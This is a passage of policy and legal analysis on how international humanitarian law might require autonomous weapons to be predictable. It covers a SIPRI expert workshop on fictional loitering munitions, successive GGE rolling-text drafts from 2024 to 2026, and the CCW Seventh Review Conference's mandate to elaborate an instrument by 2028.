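SIPRI tried to find out where people would draw the line in particular cases. On 22 and 23 January 2024 it brought together 22 experts in Stockholm, including government lawyers and policy advisers, academics, and people from civil society and the ICRC. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) describes the results without attributing views to individuals. Most participants were IHL lawyers, so the numbers below are not a guide to opinion among states.

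The participants discussed two fictional loitering munitions, the Alpha-100 for attacking vehicles and the Beta-100 for attacking people, each in two variations. They first considered each design as if reviewing a new weapon, and then decided what restrictions it would need on a particular mission.

| Munition | Target and place | How it recognises targets | Accuracy in tests | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
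| Alpha-100 | Tanks in an empty combat zone | Hand-written rules | 85% | Most tolerated it |
| Alpha, improved | Tanks between two villages | Machine learning | 95% | About half ruled out machine learning |
| Alpha, for trucks | Pick-up trucks with gun turrets, on a highway | Machine learning | 88% | More than half ruled out targets of this kind |
| Beta-100 | Soldiers in mountain trenches | Deep learning | 85% | Evenly split |
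| Beta, for commanders | Particular commanders in cities | Facial recognition | 85% | Split over any use near civilians |
| Beta, for civilians | Civilians who appear ready to use force | Weapons, posture and emotion | 85% | All rejected it |

The munitions were meant mainly for places where the enemy blocks communications, so nobody could supervise them or call them back. This removed one of the three kinds of control and made the other two more important. Many participants thought such weapons acceptable only in very narrow cases, such as an attack on a large military installation with no civilians nearby. Others considered supervision desirable but not legally necessary if users could still judge the situation properly.

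Many participants said that 85 per cent accuracy was too low in any context. Others wanted to know what happened the other 15 per cent of the time, since a munition that simply hits the ground may do little harm. Participants agreed that a weapon with accuracy of 50 per cent or less would probably be indiscriminate everywhere.

How often a munition selects the wrong target depends on where it is used as well as on its stated accuracy. Suppose that a munition examines 20 tanks and 100 other vehicles, and that "85 per cent accuracy" means it misclassifies 15 per cent of each. It will classify 17 tanks and 15 other vehicles as tanks, so nearly half of its apparent targets will be wrong. At 95 per cent accuracy, 5 of its 24 apparent targets will be wrong. In an area that contains only tanks, neither version can attack the wrong kind of vehicle. The Alpha-100's accuracy also fell to 65 per cent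 in cluttered surroundings, so a user who knew only the headline figure would be badly misinformed.

The improved Alpha used machine learning and made fewer errors, but its users would know less about how it worked. About half the participants thought this made it unacceptable, because users could not sufficiently anticipate and control the consequences. The other half would have allowed it with strict limits on time and area. This is close to the distinction between technical predictability and predictability of process, and the participants evidently disagreed about which mattered more. They agreed much more about weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after activation. Most would prohibit them, because such a weapon can change without its users knowing.

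Opponents of the Beta-100 argued that it might attack soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Its designers had trained it to recognise raised arms, but people can surrender in other ways. Its defenders replied that the users, not the weapon, assess whether soldiers are still fighting, and that existing practice allows some delay between that assessment and the strike. Several participants would have refused on ethical grounds to use it, even if it was lawful.

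### Combining sources of unpredictability

Participants often judged combinations of features rather than single features. Bruun groups the sources of unpredictability under the system, the target and the environment. Machine learning makes the system less predictable, a target such as a pick-up truck may stop being used for military purposes after launch, and civilians may enter the area. Many participants thought predictability in one respect could compensate for unpredictability in another, but most found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, if it had more than one unpredictable feature.

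This fits the participants' reactions fairly well. Most tolerated the original Alpha-100, which used fixed rules against tanks in an empty area. The version for trucks was unpredictable in all three respects.

Counting features is crude, though, because it leaves out how unpredictable each one is. Two features that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making an attack unlawful give a combined chance of about 2 per cent, yet they would count for more than a single feature with a 30 per cent chance. The method seems better suited to deciding which cases need a closer look than to deciding which are lawful.

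Bruun found that most of the assessments relied on the idea that users must be able to "reasonably anticipate and control" a weapon's behaviour and effects. This is broader than the 2020 standard of reasonable certainty about effects. It also covers behaviour, which brings in something like operational predictability, and it requires users to be able to do something about a bad outcome as well as foresee it. Participants thought that, to meet this test, users should know what triggers the weapon, how often it fails in different conditions, and how civilians move around the target and in the wider area.

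Bruun also counts developers, the people who label training data, and procurement officials as users, because many of the important decisions happen long before an attack. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it could weaken the test. The Patriot's testers knew that it could misclassify aircraft, but its crews did not. If knowledge anywhere in the organisation were enough, the Patriot might have passed. Boulanin and colleagues had been firmer, insisting that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

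## States try to write predictability into rules, 2021 to 2026

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended a treaty that would make predictability a legal requirement. It had urged states to limit autonomous weapons since 2015, but had not specified whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies could use them, and would require human supervision.

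The ICRC argued that some unpredictable weapons are already illegal, because customary IHL prohibits weapons whose effects attackers cannot limit as the law requires. Users who can't reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike can't limit its effects. They also can't explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Lawyers who review a weapon before it enters service can't determine whether it is lawful if they can't understand how it works.

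The proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army might lawfully use a munition over empty sea but not over a city. People must also be able to explain a weapon's effects, as well as predict them. Suppose a weapon's image classifier recognises tanks correctly in 999 of 1,000 trials in a desert, and a commander uses it only there. The commander can predict its effects fairly well, but nobody can explain the one error. Whether the ban would cover this weapon depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

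Holland Michel's work on predictability shows why it is hard to write into rules. All sides agree that weapons need some predictability, but there is no standard way to measure it and no threshold that suits every weapon and mission. The radar-hunting munition, for example, had a 1 per cent chance of meeting an unknown radar on a short search and a 39 per cent chance on a long one. A 5 per cent limit would allow the short search and forbid the long one. But the short search could be worse if the radar in the small area stood on a hospital roof and those in the large area stood on uninhabited hilltops. A limit on probability alone does not account for how much harm a surprise would do, which proportionality requires attackers to consider.

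### Two drafts and a directive

In 2023 two groups of states brought rival drafts to the GGE. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed articles based on existing IHL, with legal reviews, rigorous testing and training as the main ways to comply with it. A Latin American-led group proposed a new binding protocol to the CCW that would require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. This proposal put more weight on whether people could foresee the weapons' effects than the first draft did.

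The difference matters when a munition performs in war exactly as it did in trials but its user does not know who is near its targets. Testers could approve the munition, and under the first approach the commander would then have to apply the ordinary rules of attack. The second approach makes foresight a separate condition of using the weapon. A careful commander might reach the same decision under both approaches, but under the first, a less careful one could more easily treat the test results as permission.

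The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, combines the two ideas to some extent. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that an autonomous weapon will function as anticipated, even against an enemy who adapts, which is largely a matter of technical predictability. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. Those limits help the commander foresee effects, but the directive sets no numerical standard, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting any other state.

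### Four words in the rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, tried to combine the states' proposals in a rolling text. The *Chair's summary* (2024) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) reproduces the first version, which delegates discussed that August. That version prohibited using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled". It also required their effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". To that end, it required states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks.

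The second rule blurred the ICRC's distinction by applying all four adjectives to effects. An effect can be predictable, but reliability is a property of the weapon.

Some delegates thought the four notions could help to deal with AI in weapons, while many wanted a shared understanding of the words first. A few wanted to delete the notions because they were "not intrinsic to IHL". The chair did not name the states that held each view.

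Further versions followed in November 2024 and in March and May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the version of 8 November 2024 still prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By 18 December 2025, that prohibition and all four adjectives were gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says only that such judgement and control "is needed", and lists ways in which states "should" ensure it.

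The revised text kept the ban on unforeseeable effects but replaced "controlled" with "limited", so states could not use a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The new word is closer to the customary rule on indiscriminate weapons, which may have made it easier to accept. It is also a weaker requirement, since an attacker can limit a munition's effects with a small warhead and a short flight but have no control over it after launch.

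The December version moved control to the list of things states "should" do. Under it, they should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects, including by limiting targets, time and area. The first version had made these limits obligations. But the December wording is clearer about who needs to foresee the effects. Knowledge held only by a weapon's testers, as with the Patriot, would not have been enough.

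The four words reappeared in 2026 in a text that the chair revised after a session in March and circulated on 7 July as part of a draft final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a requirement that the functions by which a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets be adequately predictable and reliable, as well as requirements of traceability and explainability. The ICRC asked states to keep these provisions together with the ban on unforeseeable effects.

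| Version | Rule on effects | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" | Apply to the weapon's effects |
| December 2025 | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Absent |
| July 2026 | No use if users cannot anticipate and limit effects as IHL requires | Apply to the weapon's operation and functioning |

The July draft separated a weapon's functions from its effects better than the first version had. Testers can examine how a weapon identifies targets, and commanders can judge what will happen if it is used in a particular town. An anti-radar munition with a dependable seeker could meet the requirement on functions wherever its user sent it. Only the rule on effects would prohibit launching it over a city without knowing what was beside the radars.

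### The last week of the GGE

The requirement on functions was still controversial when the GGE met for its final week. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the requirement's terms as agreed IHL or interpret them in the same way, according to a machine transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He kept the paragraph because many others considered it very important, and added an explanation of the terms. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability. The United States asked more generally for the text to distinguish accurately between legal principles and other measures.

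The chair made another small change to the same paragraph. He said it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would now ensure that it "can be understood". But unless states also train crews, such information may never reach them, as happened with the Patriot's test results.

On the last day the chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. A weapon falls within the description if it chooses its targets from a category, such as any tank in an area. It may not if the attackers have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. This distinction resembles the ICRC's point that autonomous weapons are unpredictable because users don't know what the weapons will hit. However, attackers who have identified a column of tanks may still not foresee that it will stop beside a school.

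The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Beforehand, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations. In its view, even paragraphs with the word "must", including the one on effects, reflected only obligations that each state already had. A state that reads the paragraph on effects this way could accept it without changing its conduct.

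In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair summarized the result. He described measures to reduce risk based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not mention predictability, reliability or explainability, though a short speech might not list every term. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

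One of those paragraphs, on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, had disappeared on 3 September. The chair explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also wanted flexibility on human judgement, and that it and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

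Even so, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that supported using the text as a basis for negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. They had endorsed versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the last changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also describes the adopted report as a sufficient foundation, although one that did not fully reflect the group's progress.

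### Is predictability a workable legal requirement?

If states don't agree on what "predictable" means, each can decide that its own weapons qualify. But IHL already uses words that require judgement, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, so a rule can be useful without a numerical threshold. States may also disagree about what has to be predictable, not just how predictable it has to be. Drafters can settle what has to be predictable by specifying effects, functions or both, but they can't settle the degree of predictability with a definition.

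Critics also point out that a predictability requirement would not prevent the worst outcomes, since a weapon that killed everyone in a fenced district would have predictable effects. This is an objection to relying on predictability alone. The December text separately prohibited attacks on civilians. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable they are. The July draft contained no such ban.

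More specific limits can serve some of the same purpose as a rule requiring predictable effects. The December text would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understands as things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The July draft omitted the restriction. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change its status. It is also easier to check whether a munition's target profile includes buses than whether its effects are "adequately" predictable. But the restriction could only supplement a rule on effects, because it would not protect people standing next to a tank.

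The objection about testing is harder to answer. Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, argued in 2025 that tests cannot establish predictability for systems that learn from data. The limits of testing support this argument, at least for untested conditions, even if states run the "realistic simulations" in the December text or the tests in realistic and varied environments in the July draft.

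One reply is that a legal requirement doesn't have to be one that every weapon can meet. If nobody can establish what a learned system will do in a city, the rule on effects gives a reason not to use it there. The same system might meet the rule in a desert that closely matches the conditions it was tested in. The objection therefore counts more against certain uses of these weapons than against the rule.

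That reply assumes that states will admit what they don't know. But the army that wants to use a weapon will usually decide whether the tests are adequate, and it may have secret data that outsiders can't check. Suppose an army tests a munition in ten towns and finds no serious error, then uses it in an eleventh where the rubble looks different. The army can present the tests as evidence of predictability, while a critic can say that they didn't cover the conditions that mattered. The rolling text encouraged states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, but didn't create an independent body to settle such disputes.

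A narrower rule would at least deal with weapons that change during an attack. The first rolling text prohibited the system from modifying its mission parameters without human judgement and appropriate control. Under the December version, states should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify them without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still allow a machine-learning system whose software stays fixed, and it leaves room to argue about which changes are significant. But engineers can switch off learning and check that it is off, which is easier than proving that they can foresee a weapon's behaviour.

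### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and critical account of the conference. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States pushed for weaker language, and the majority could not outvote them.

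On Friday afternoon the draft called for a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate". During the night the protocol was replaced by an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full name refers to prohibitions or restrictions on certain weapons. The conference dropped both expressions and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

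The decision left the instrument's legal force open, so states could eventually adopt a binding protocol or a document that only describes good practice. A rule on foreseeable effects in a protocol would bind the states that joined, even if they disagreed about some cases, while a state could endorse the same rule in a non-binding document and keep its existing policy, subject to the IHL that already applies to it.

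The new mandate also does not guarantee a place for the rolling text. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse its set of elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so even an endorsement would not oblige states to keep the wording. Løvold describes the planned instrument as having "no clear content". Supporters of a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects can use the GGE's text as a starting point, but every party, including Russia and the United States, will have to accept the ban again.
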